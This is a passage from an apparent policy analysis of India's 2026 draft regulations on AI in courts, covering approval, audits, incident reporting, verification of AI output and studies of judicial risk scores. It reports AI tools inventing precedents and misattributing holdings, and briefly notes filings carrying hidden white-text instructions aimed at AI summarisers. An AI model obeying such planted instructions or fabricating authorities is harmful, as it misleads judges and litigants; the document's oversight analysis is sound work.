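The Technical and Ethical Impact Assessment covers the tool's purpose and design, its training data, its security, and the risks of bias, error and misuse in court. It must also explain how human review will work and what happens if the tool harms someone. The draft does not specify who writes the assessment. The supplier is the obvious candidate because it knows the training data, but it has a conflict of interest because it wants the contract. The draft also sets no minimum standard for performance, so a committee could lawfully approve a tool even if a thorough assessment showed that it performs badly.

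The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. At a rate of 5%, the transcript of a 2,000-word deposition contains about 100 errors. Most will be harmless, but the measure gives a missing "not" the same weight as a missing "the". A court would therefore want a separate count of errors in negatives, names, dates and amounts.

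An average can also hide poor results for particular groups of witnesses. *Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, a response from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, proposes testing separately by caste, religion, sex, gender, disability, language and economic status, and recording the results in the AI register. A named officer or body would then certify that any remaining disparity is acceptable for the approved purpose. For a transcription tool, language and accent probably matter most, and a committee could test for both fairly cheaply with existing recordings.

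Under the same response, the assessment would cover the reviewers as well as the software. The tool would have to display its uncertainty alongside each output and log how often officers accept or override it, so that an officer who never changes anything would prompt an inquiry. But a very low correction rate could also mean that the tool is very good, so an auditor would have to listen to a sample of the recordings to tell whether the officer was missing errors.

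Testing is optional under the draft regulations, because regulation 36 provides that the committee "may" order it "in suitable cases". DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026) nevertheless lists it as a step "before full-scale deployment". National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) would make it compulsory for high-risk tools. That seems right for tools that record testimony, because a transcript error can remain uncorrected when the case reaches appeal.

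During testing, nobody may use a tool's output in a real decision. A pilot like Kerala's would therefore need ordinary approval first if its transcripts went into the record of actual cases. Mishra, Narain and colleagues, a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University, object in *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* that a live trial is meant to show how a tool works under real conditions, including whether it disrupts anything. But a court could avoid that risk and still learn most of what it needs by running the software on separate equipment while a stenographer makes the official record, then comparing the two versions.

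### Approval, contracts and the register

If the tool comes from a private supplier, the AI Committee must also approve the supplier after evaluating its technical capability, data security and finances, among other things. Regulation 46 prescribes much of the contract. The supplier must document the tool's architecture and training data, let the AI Secretariat inspect it, and indemnify the court for harm caused by defects. It may not retrain a model on court data without the committee's written approval. If the tool processes sensitive data about parties or witnesses, it must run on the court's premises or in a sovereign cloud.

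These terms cover nonprofits, because the definition of a private entity includes trusts and societies. They don't cover tools built by the government, such as LegRAA. Those tools still need an assessment, approval and audits, but regulation 46 doesn't require the National Informatics Centre to hand over documentation or report incidents, though private suppliers must do both. This omission is odd because the government is often a party in the cases.

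The Takshashila Institution supports most of these terms but worries that some will put off capable suppliers. One such term requires courts to own, or hold a permanent free licence to, any tool developed with their data or resources. The institution would let suppliers keep their general-purpose models and limit public ownership to tools built mainly on court data. This is reasonable because no large AI company is likely to give up rights in a model that one customer has adapted to Indian depositions.

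Approval covers a specific purpose. If the supplier adds a feature that summarises testimony, regulation 11 requires a separate approval with reasons. The AI register would list the purpose, the supplier, the approval date and any conditions, and include records of assessments, audits and incidents. Regulation 37 assigns the register to "each Court", a term that includes every trial court, although Chambers and Partners describes it as the secretariat's job. Read literally, the regulation would require thousands of registers. One register per state would be easier to keep accurate and much easier to search.

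The draft doesn't clearly give the public a right to see the register. Putting it on the court's website is "subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security", and a court could use any of these to justify withholding an embarrassing audit. A lawyer with doubts about a transcript would want to know how the tool performed in its last audit, so a final version should at least require courts to publish audit results.

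### The fast track

The AI Secretariat can approve some tools without the committee. A tool qualifies if it does only administrative work without using the parties' personal data, doesn't affect adjudicative functions, and is "functionally similar" to an approved tool. The draft sets out this route twice, and the second version, in regulation 46(7), adds a thirty-day limit. The secretariat keeps a separate register of the tools it approves this way.

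Transcription of testimony can't qualify. Many listing tools probably can't either, since a hearing list normally contains the parties' names. A program that assigns courtrooms based on room size and expected hearing length could qualify.

The safeguards are weak for the tools that do qualify. Regulation 35 requires an impact assessment before the Appropriate Authority approves a tool, but the secretariat is not that authority, so a fast-tracked tool can apparently skip the assessment. The secretariat can then certify the same tool as reliable, after which nobody has to verify its individual outputs. The secretariat alone could therefore put a tool into use and end routine checking without any judge on the AI Committee considering it.

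Similarity is also a poor test of quality. Two programs may both check new filings for defects, but one may reject twice as many valid filings as the other. Mishra and colleagues add that the test is reliable only if a tool stays the same, and generative tools keep changing. The National Law University, Jodhpur objects to another criterion, administrative purpose, and would reserve the fast track for tools that a preliminary impact assessment has classified as low-risk. The secretariat would need some time for these assessments, but a short one for a courtroom scheduler should take less than thirty days.

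### Updates, incidents and suspension

A yearly audit works best for software that rarely changes. Suppliers may update a cloud-hosted model every week, so the tool in use in December may differ a good deal from the one the committee approved in January. SFLC.in's *Comments on the draft 'Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence'* (2026) criticises the lack of specific provisions for reviewing updates. The National Law University, Jodhpur, proposes that any material update void the approval and send the tool back through the fast track.

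That proposal has two problems. The fast track, as drafted, excludes transcription tools. And if approvals lapsed every few weeks, reassessment would probably become a formality, or trial courts would keep losing the tool mid-case. A simpler rule would let the supplier change the model only after the new version performs at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of recordings. The university's other suggestion is to approve the underlying model once at the national level and each court application separately. That would also save work, since a dozen tools may use the same model.

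An AI incident is any event in which a tool's use or failure causes harm, infringes a right, disrupts a court process or breaches data security, or creates a substantial risk of doing so. Reporting depends heavily on the officer who supervises the tool, who must immediately tell the secretariat about any error with potential legal consequences. The secretariat records incidents in a database and shares the lessons with other High Courts and the Apex Body. This sharing is one of the better ideas in the draft, because a fault in Kerala's transcripts may well appear in another state that uses the same software.

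But the supervising officer may also have certified the faulty transcript. Reporting the error then means admitting to having missed it, under rules that make the officer solely accountable for decisions made with AI. A busy officer could easily correct the transcript without reporting the error, and the database would then have no record that the software drops negatives. Lawyers and witnesses have more reason to report such errors, but regulation 39 gives them no way to do so.

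Regulation 21 lets the AI Committee suspend a tool only for violating one of the prohibitions in regulation 20, and only "after due enquiry". A transcription tool that makes too many mistakes hasn't violated any of them, so the committee would have to rely on its general power to "direct remedial measures" after an incident, which presumably includes suspension. The National Law University, Jodhpur proposes giving the Apex Body an express power to suspend or revoke approvals, including immediately in an emergency. It also proposes that tools in breach of regulation 20 be suspended during the inquiry. Mishra and colleagues point out that regulation 21 doesn't specify who must report a violation and provides for no action against the individual who committed it.

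If the court loses the tool, it follows the fall-back protocol. For depositions, this means going back to a typist or to the judge's own dictation. Regulation 42 requires periodic tests of the protocol. These tests are important because a court that has used software for five years may no longer employ enough people who can take down testimony at speed. The draft requires "every High Court" to write a protocol but has no equivalent requirement for the Supreme Court.

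### Whether outsiders should do the audits

Regulation 38(2) requires "in-house" audits and forbids sharing source code, algorithms or datasets with any third party "for an audit outside the Court premises". The court has good reason to protect the data, since the recordings may include testimony about sexual violence, but the rule also prevents outsiders from verifying what the court reports about its own tools.

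The rule that keeps audits in-house is especially awkward because the bodies that supervise AI tools also build them. Two committees of the Apex Body have instructions to "innovate, develop and deploy" AI to help with adjudication, while the same hierarchy approves and audits the resulting tools. Mishra and colleagues want to separate the two functions. They also observe that most AI systems depend on cloud infrastructure outside court buildings, so requiring audits on the premises doesn't match how the tools run.

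Technical capacity is another difficulty. Mrudula and Harikrishnan's *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations* questions whether an AI Secretariat will have the expertise to evaluate complex private systems, especially opaque ones. Twenty-five High Courts would need this expertise at the same time. Some of them would probably rely on the supplier to explain the tool, so their audits wouldn't really be in-house.

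Several commenters would allow external auditors under strict confidentiality. The Takshashila Institution suggests security-cleared auditors, working inside the court's testing facility where necessary. The National Law University, Jodhpur proposes a panel of vetted firms, like the one India's national auditor uses, and distinguishes access to source code from an audit of how the tool behaves. This distinction addresses much of the secrecy argument, because an auditor can measure how often the software mistranscribes testimony by using recordings and correct transcripts, without the source code. Staged recordings would avoid exposing any real witness.

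The existing text may already permit some of this. The ban on sharing applies to audits "outside the Court premises", so an independent expert who works in the building arguably conducts an in-house audit. Regulation 12(2) supports this reading because it requires "independent oversight" for uses that pose higher risks to liberty or legal rights. But a cautious secretariat would probably read "in-house" as meaning its own staff, so the final text should clarify this.

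### European and Brazilian approaches

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which begin in December 2027, would probably not apply to ordinary transcription software, but they would apply to a tool that reads the facts of a case and suggests precedents. Most of the duties in Articles 9 to 15 fall on the provider, which must manage risks throughout the tool's life, test it against metrics chosen in advance, use suitable training data, state the tool's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that people can oversee it effectively.

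Article 26 requires the court, as deployer, to follow the tool's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the tool. If the court has reason to think the tool endangers fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. An Indian trial court has no comparable duty to suspend use before the committee inquires. Article 27 also requires the court to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first use and notify the regulator of the results.

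EU oversight is weaker than India's before deployment, because the provider of a court tool certifies its own compliance without approval by judges or an outside body. It is stronger after deployment, because a national regulator can demand documentation and, under certain conditions, source code, though it may not interfere with judges' judicial work. The EU AI Act also requires a new assessment after any update that amounts to a "substantial modification", a term that will presumably cause many disputes.

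Brazil has gone furthest in sharing tools. The state court of Rondônia developed Sinapses, which the National Council of Justice turned into a national platform where courts store, test, train, distribute and audit AI models. A court that wants to classify new filings can look there for a model another court has built instead of buying its own. India's draft has a central record of tools and evaluations, kept by a research centre under the Apex Body, but the record isn't a platform for running them. Sinapses is less useful for commercial language models than for models courts build themselves, because companies keep the commercial models on their own servers.

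### Tools already in use

Most of India's court AI would enter this system without prior approval. Regulation 41 gives the AI Secretariat a year from commencement to review existing tools, including Kerala's transcription tool, which can apparently keep running in the meantime. According to LiveLaw, the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association wants immediate audits instead, including of SUPACE, SUVAS and the Supreme Court's real-time transcription. Mishra and colleagues found no published assessment of the error rates of tools such as SUVAS and SUPACE, and they would make an independent evaluation a condition of continued use. They are right to want an independent evaluation, because a compliance review could confirm that SUVAS's paperwork is complete without establishing how many of its translations are wrong.

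The association also wants to slow new approvals through a phased rollout, keep AI out of functions that directly affect litigants until adequate safeguards exist, and ban black-box systems in high-risk work. The ban could rule out modern speech recognition for testimony, which relies on the kind of neural network the association considers impossible to explain. That would be a mistake if the tool proved more accurate than a human typist, because a court can check a transcript against the recording and, unlike with legal reasoning, doesn't need an explanation.

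Mrudula and Harikrishnan ask for a baseline study of how courts already use AI, then pilots in a few courts, followed by an independent assessment that the public can read. They also propose periodic "social audits", perhaps under retired Supreme Court judges, with members from civil society.

The bar association wants more advocates in the governing bodies, and the draft reserves no seat for one on a High Court's AI Committee. It also argues that the Supreme Court can't bind the High Courts under Article 145 of the Constitution, which lets it make rules about its own procedure. If so, each High Court could decline to follow the Apex Body's "minimum mandatory standards." Mishra and colleagues suggest rules for the Supreme Court and a model framework for the High Courts to adopt. This would be legally safer but would probably leave approval standards uneven across states for years.

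### The phone in a judge's pocket

Audits and registers cover only the tools that a court knows about. Even a perfect audit of court-supplied tools would have missed some known failures, because they came from other tools. The National Law University, Jodhpur cites a Karnataka trial judge who relied on precedents invented by ChatGPT, and a tax tribunal in Bengaluru that recalled an order based on fictitious judgments from the same chatbot.

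The draft covers a chatbot on a private phone because its definition of an AI system includes any application that performs tasks connected with a court process. Using one without approval therefore breaks the rules. Pasting a witness's statement into it would usually also breach regulation 48, which bars sending sensitive judicial data to an outside system without written authorisation. But such use is hard to detect, and Mrudula and Harikrishnan observe that the draft has no mechanism for monitoring AI use outside the approved list or for assigning liability when it causes harm. Even when someone reports such a use, the only remedy regulation 21 names is suspending the AI system, which a High Court can't do to ChatGPT.

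Some courts approve a short list of general-purpose AI tools. New York's state court system adopted an interim policy in October 2025 that limits judges and staff to approved generative AI products and requires training. The list included Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and the free version of ChatGPT, but nobody may enter confidential material into a public chatbot. The policy covers court work on any device, including personal phones. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 instead encourages individual courts to set their own policies.

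Brazil's more permissive Resolution 615 lets judges subscribe privately to a commercial AI assistant if their court doesn't provide one. The conditions include training and a ban on entering confidential case material. Courts lose some control over which tools judges use, but judges are more likely to follow the rules on data.

New York's approach looks more suitable for India, mainly because it gives judges AI tools they may use. According to Mrudula and Harikrishnan, a 2024 UNESCO survey found that 44% of responding judges used ChatGPT or similar tools for work, while only 9% had received any training or information about AI. A High Court is unlikely to stop such common use by leaving chatbots off a register. It could approve one general assistant that runs on secure servers, train judges to use it, and let staff report mistakes made with other tools without being automatically disciplined.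 Some people would take advantage of that leniency, but the incident database would include errors that are now found only when a losing party looks up a citation.

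## How AI output is checked before a judge relies on it

Approval and yearly audits measure how well a tool works in general, but they can't establish that a particular judgment it found is real, so somebody also has to check each output before a judge relies on it. The checker compares a precedent against the law reports, a summary against the case file, and a transcript against the recording.

### Checking a precedent

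The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) records in unusual detail what can happen when nobody makes these checks. A bank had applied to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. The National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai admitted the application in August 2024, citing six supposed Supreme Court authorities for the view that the guarantee had survived a corporate restructuring. The appeal tribunal repeated all six in September 2025 and upheld the order. The problem was discovered only when the lawyer for one of the company's directors told the Supreme Court that the authorities were fake and probably AI-generated.

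A full check of a precedent has five steps:

1. Look up the citation in an official law report or an established database.
2. Compare the case name, court and date with those in the AI output.
3. Open the judgment at the cited paragraph and read the quotation against it.
4. Read enough of the rest to see whether the judgment supports the point.
5. Find out whether a later judgment or statute has overruled or changed it.

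The Supreme Court's judges examined the six authorities themselves. The last column below gives the earliest step that would have exposed each one.

| Authority, as the tribunal cited it | What the Supreme Court found | Step that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* | No such citation | 1 |
| *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications* | No such citation | 1 |
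| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* | No such citation | 1 |
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* | The citation belongs to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*, and the paragraph does not exist | 2 |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* | Correct citation, invented paragraph | 3 |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* | Correct citation, invented paragraph | 3 |

Looking up the citations exposes only three of the six. The State Bank reference leads to a real Supreme Court judgment, so the checker has to notice that the parties are different. Comparing the parties doesn't expose *Everest Kento* or *Canara Bank*, because the tribunal gave the correct names and references for both judgments but attributed paragraphs to them that no judge wrote. These two are arguably the most dangerous of the six, since a lawyer who recognises the name of a case has less reason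 to open the judgment.

The first three steps were enough to expose these errors, but other AI mistakes get through them. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described this problem in the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big American legal databases. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity may answer that the courts are split and cite a case that doesn't support that answer.

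*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must support the proposition it is cited for in the relevant jurisdiction and forum, at the relevant date and stage of the proceedings. A Bombay High Court ruling, for instance, binds trial courts in Maharashtra but is only persuasive in Kerala. If an AI memo presents the ruling to a Kerala trial judge as binding, the memo is wrong even if every quotation is accurate.

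The fifth step is the easiest to forget. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* repeats an example in which Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. A checker who confirmed only that the case existed would have missed the error. This step is also hard to do for free, because free American databases don't show whether a precedent is still good law (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). An Indian trial judge without a commercial subscription may well have the same difficulty.

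All five steps start from the cases the tool supplied, so they won't reveal a contrary judgment that the tool left out. To find one, the judge needs a separate search or help from the lawyers. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the bank's affidavit indicated that its lawyers had not cited the six authorities and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. If the tribunal had shown the list to both sides before deciding, the company's lawyers would have had good reason to look the cases up.

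### How often research tools are wrong

The best recent figures on invented citations come from Liu and colleagues. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or carried the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test. At that rate, a document with ten citations has a roughly even chance of containing at least one bad citation, or somewhat less if the errors cluster in the same documents.

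These are lower bounds, because the researchers applied only the first two steps. The figures also stop at late 2025, and several generations of models have come out since. But newer models created extra work for checkers because they cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous and so harder to verify.

Commercial research tools search a legal database before answering, which reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. According to Demir's summary, the tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. The paper's 2024 preprint reported that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. A tool's accuracy and hallucination rates don't add up to 100% because it can also refuse to answer or give an incomplete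 answer.

Those figures are now mostly out of date because, as LLRX notes, the study predates both companies' newer assistants, Protégé and CoCounsel. The research company Vals AI published a newer benchmark in October 2025, in which both specialist and general AI tools were more accurate than lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large supplier, vLex, withdrew before publication. A court that buys one of the big commercial products today therefore seems to have no recent independent error rate to rely on and would have to measure one itself.

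Demir tested what newer models do when no correct authority is available. Each question showed a passage from an American judgment with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and the model had to choose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models might do considerably better. Still, if a judge asks a chatbot for authority on a point that no case supports, it may supply one anyway.

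AI can also help with the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and asked AI agents with access to legal databases to find them. An agent running GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, caught only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. The GPT-5 agent found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

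False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags on ordinary filings, because half of the excerpts from the briefs contained a planted error, far more than a court would normally see. A missing database entry is also weak evidence of fabrication. The test included 132 genuine citations that could not be found in the free database CourtListener, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them. A clerk should therefore check a second source before suggesting that a lawyer invented a case.

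An AI checker seems useful for deciding which citations a person should open first. The rest still need checking, since even the GPT-5 agent missed about one error in six. None of these studies tested Indian law, and there is little reason to assume the rates would be the same there.

### Checking summaries, transcripts and translations

An AI summary needs checking against the case file in both directions. The checker finds the page in the file that supports each statement in the summary, which catches invented facts and is fairly quick if the tool gives page references. Catching omissions means going from the file to the summary, and this requires somebody to know what the file contains. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucination as inherent in these tools and focuses on showing the human reviewer both kinds of error.

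Checking an AI summary for omissions is slower than checking the statements it contains. One compromise is for the checker to list every claim, defence and requested remedy in the pleadings before opening the summary, then look for each item in it. If a tenant's complaint about a defective eviction notice is on the list but not in the summary, the omission is obvious. The checker has to write the list directly from the pleadings, because a second AI tool may leave out the same thing as the first.

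A filing can contain hidden instructions to AI tools, for example in white text on a white page. This is a further reason to read the original, as the High Court of Australia advises. A second AI summary is not a reliable check, because the second tool may read the same hidden text. Copying the whole document into a plain text editor will often reveal the instructions, but a judge who has read the visible pages already knows what the parties argued.

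The Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations require a Designated Officer to review transcripts and certify their accuracy, but don't specify how. An officer who only reads the transcript will catch garbled sentences but miss a fluent one that has lost a "not". To catch that, the officer has to listen to the recording, at least for the passages with negatives, names, dates and amounts. The draft doesn't require courts to keep the recording, and without it nobody can repeat the check if a party later disputes the text.

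Under Indian criminal procedure, the court reads the evidence back to the witness, who can point out mistakes. This safeguard is older than AI transcripts but suits them well, because only the witness knows exactly what they meant to say. It works less well if the court records a Malayalam speaker's evidence in English, because the witness then depends on an interpreter to catch mistakes.

The draft is looser on translations, requiring human verification of "accuracy and fidelity to the original" but not a signed certificate. The checker has to read both languages and compare the texts, since a translation that turns "may" into "shall" can still read well on its own. Having the software translate the text back into the original language can reveal gross errors, but the software may make the same mistake in both directions, so the two versions can match even when the translation is wrong.

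### Two American orders that skipped the check

In the summer of 2025, two U.S. federal judges issued orders containing errors generated by AI, although both judges had review procedures. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them to explain.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case, *In re CorMedix*, 23 days after issuing it and one day after defence lawyers wrote to the court. According to Grassley (2025), the lawyers complained that the opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody alleged they had made, and quoted passages that the cited decisions don't contain. The opinion also said that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. The cited cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have caught these errors.

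Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Chambers policy already prohibited this, but the judge had communicated the policy only by word of mouth. Draft opinions normally went through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool, but in this case the court docketed an early draft before that review.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a civil rights case on 20 July 2025 and replaced it three days later. Grassley's letter to Wingate lists errors in the original order, which named people who were not parties, misquoted a statute, and cited declarations from four individuals who appear nowhere in the case. Wingate (2025) confirmed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket, but he blamed the errors on a lapse in human oversight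 because the court had issued an early draft without the normal review.

Both judges then changed their procedures. Neals made the unwritten ban on generative AI a written policy and strengthened the multi-level review, though the letter doesn't describe the new steps. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before the judge sees it. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach copies to the final draft.

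Wingate's printouts are a good idea, mainly because a draft without them is visibly unfinished. Both chambers already had checks that might have caught the errors, but a draft could reach the docket without going through them. The printouts cover only case law, though, and the errors Grassley listed in Wingate's order involved the parties, the statute and the evidence. The second clerk would have to compare the draft with the docket to catch those errors. Neals's written ban is clearer than a spoken one, but the intern was already breaking a rule. A simpler safeguard for both chambers would be for the person who files orders to refuse any draft without a signed checklist.

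Neither judge's court had a detailed national rule to follow at the time. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July, after both judges had withdrawn their orders. The Office recommends that users independently verify all AI-generated output and reminds them that they are accountable for the work.

### "Reasonable care" in the Draft Regulations

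Regulation 8(3) of the Indian draft treats every AI output used in court as advisory and requires "reasonable care" to verify its accuracy first, but the draft doesn't define reasonable care. On a lenient reading, one database search for each case would be enough, and that search would have missed half of the tribunal's bad authorities. The Australian guide is stricter. It requires staff to verify all AI-generated content against authoritative sources and forbids them to rely on it without manual review.

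A flexible standard makes some sense, because a bail order deserves more checking than an automatic hearing reminder. Regulation 12(2) supports this reading because it requires stronger safeguards where liberty or legal rights are at greater risk. When a precedent decides a case, the five steps are a small burden compared with the harm of a wrong judgment, so a judge who skipped one would struggle to call that reasonable.

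The word "accuracy" leaves another gap, because an officer who verified every sentence of a summary could claim to have complied even if the summary left out a party's main defence. The final text should also require completeness. Regulation 44 creates an AI Content Verification Authority to oversee standards, tools and protocols for checking generative AI content. The authority could fill in such details by publishing a short list of minimum steps for each kind of output.

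The exceptions are harder to defend. The first lets the responsible officer skip verification by recording reasons in writing. It doesn't limit the acceptable reasons, exclude adjudicative work or require anyone to tell the parties. Read literally, it would let a judge with a heavy caseload write "urgent matter" and rely on an unverified precedent.

However, regulation 19 makes all permitted uses subject to verification by nominated officers, and regulation 20 requires independent judicial evaluation of outputs on adjudication or sentencing, an evaluation that no authority can waive. The regulations are therefore better read as allowing an officer to skip verification only for minor matters, or perhaps where a colleague has already checked the same output. But a trial judge shouldn't have to work this out from four separate provisions.

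The Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, which came a month after the draft, leaves even less room for the exception. The court insisted that people keep complete control of judging, "with a human in the loop at every stage", and called for zero tolerance of unverified AI-generated precedents. It also held that a decision must be set aside if even a trace of fake material enters the decision-making. Neither a written waiver nor proof that the judge had taken reasonable care would save such an order, because the court's rule depends on whether the material was real, whereas Regulation 8(3) depends on how carefully the officer checked. A careful judge who is fooled by a convincing fake might escape blame, but the parties would still have to start again.

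The same judgment says that courts trust lawyers who cite precedents, and that having to verify every one would be a hardship for judges. A workable division would make lawyers check whatever they cite and attach copies, while the judge or a member of staff checks the authorities that the order relies on, which in many cases would mean opening five judgments instead of fifty.

The second exception covers tools used exclusively for administrative work. Once the AI Secretariat certifies that such a tool has "established reliability", the draft treats its outputs as verified. This probably doesn't conflict with the Supreme Court's demand for a human at every stage, because that demand concerns adjudication. But administrative errors can also decide cases. If a program that generates summonses uses an old address, the defendant may never hear about the case and lose by default. At an error rate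 of 1%, a court that sends 10,000 summonses a month would misdirect about 100.

The draft sets no minimum accuracy or expiry date for the certificate. Checking every summons by hand would lose the time the tool saves, but an officer could check a random sample each week and suspend the certificate if errors rose above a fixed level. That would keep most of the time saved and give the secretariat some evidence that the tool was still reliable.

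After the check, Regulation 40 gives the officer who supervises a tool "full discretion to accept, modify, or reject" its output, and requires the officer to use independent professional judgment. A registry officer can therefore accept a filing that the software listed as defective, without having to prove that the software was wrong. But the officer doesn't have to give reasons for accepting an output either, and accepting is easier for someone with a hundred more to review, especially given automation bias, the tendency to trust software too readily.

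The "full discretion" in regulation 40 is reasonable for deciding whether a filing is defective or which hearing should come first, but not for changing testimony. What a witness said is a question of fact, so an officer who changes a transcript should have to follow the recording. The duty to certify accuracy probably already requires this, but the final version of the regulation should explicitly limit changes to transcripts and translations to corrections that the recording or the original text supports.

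## Evidence on whether human review catches errors

Regulation 40 of the Indian draft lets a court officer reject any AI output, but this protects the parties only if the officer notices when the output is wrong. Measuring how often that happens is hard because a researcher has to know both which outputs were wrong and what the reviewer would have decided without the tool. A reviewer who agrees with the tool may have reached the same answer independently. Few studies of courts measure both.

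The longest-running evidence comes from American judges who use risk scores. India's draft bans these scores, but they are a good test of human review because researchers can compare the forecasts with what defendants did next. The evidence on language models is newer and more limited, but it concerns work closer to what Indian courts would permit.

### How judges use and override risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. Nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff were recommended for diversion from jail or prison, but the judge made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff, who differed in little except the recommendation. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points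 less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, but judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the scores were introduced. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders didn't change, because judges were more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify riskier people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In the 2024 published version, Stevenson and Doleac again found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

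Judges in Virginia tended to override risk scores in favor of young defendants. Youth raises a defendant's score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. The scores increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who spares a high-scoring 19-year-old incarceration may accept the forecast but disagree that it should decide the sentence, so a high override rate is weak evidence that judges are catching mistakes. Some overrides were also hard to defend. In the courts where the scores had most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score.

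The best-designed study of a risk score in court is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a hearing, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw the PSA. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

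Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and about 76% when they could. A court that treated every match as reliance on the tool would greatly overstate the tool's influence, because most of the matches would have occurred anyway. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool had usually recommended the harsher decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can directly observe the second kind of error, because the defendant was not released on a signature bond. Random assignment solves much of this problem. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. If judges give one to 580 of those 700 without the PSA and to 600 with it, they set unnecessary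 bail for 120 and 100 people respectively. The researchers don't know the figure of 700, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. They can observe the 580 and the 600, so they can calculate that the PSA reduced unnecessary bail by about 20 people per 1,000.

In the trial, the PSA made no significant difference to how often judges were wrong, for any of the three outcomes. Judges with the PSA also didn't get noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. However, following the PSA automatically would have produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did, and replacing the judge with a language model would also have led to worse decisions.

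These are interim results from one county. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020), also found little overall effect, with some suggestive evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. The same judges decided cases with and without the PSA, so a judge who sees the scores in half of the cases may learn to apply similar reasoning in the other half, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to study how judges' biases affect such estimates.

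### Little over-reliance in court, more in experiments

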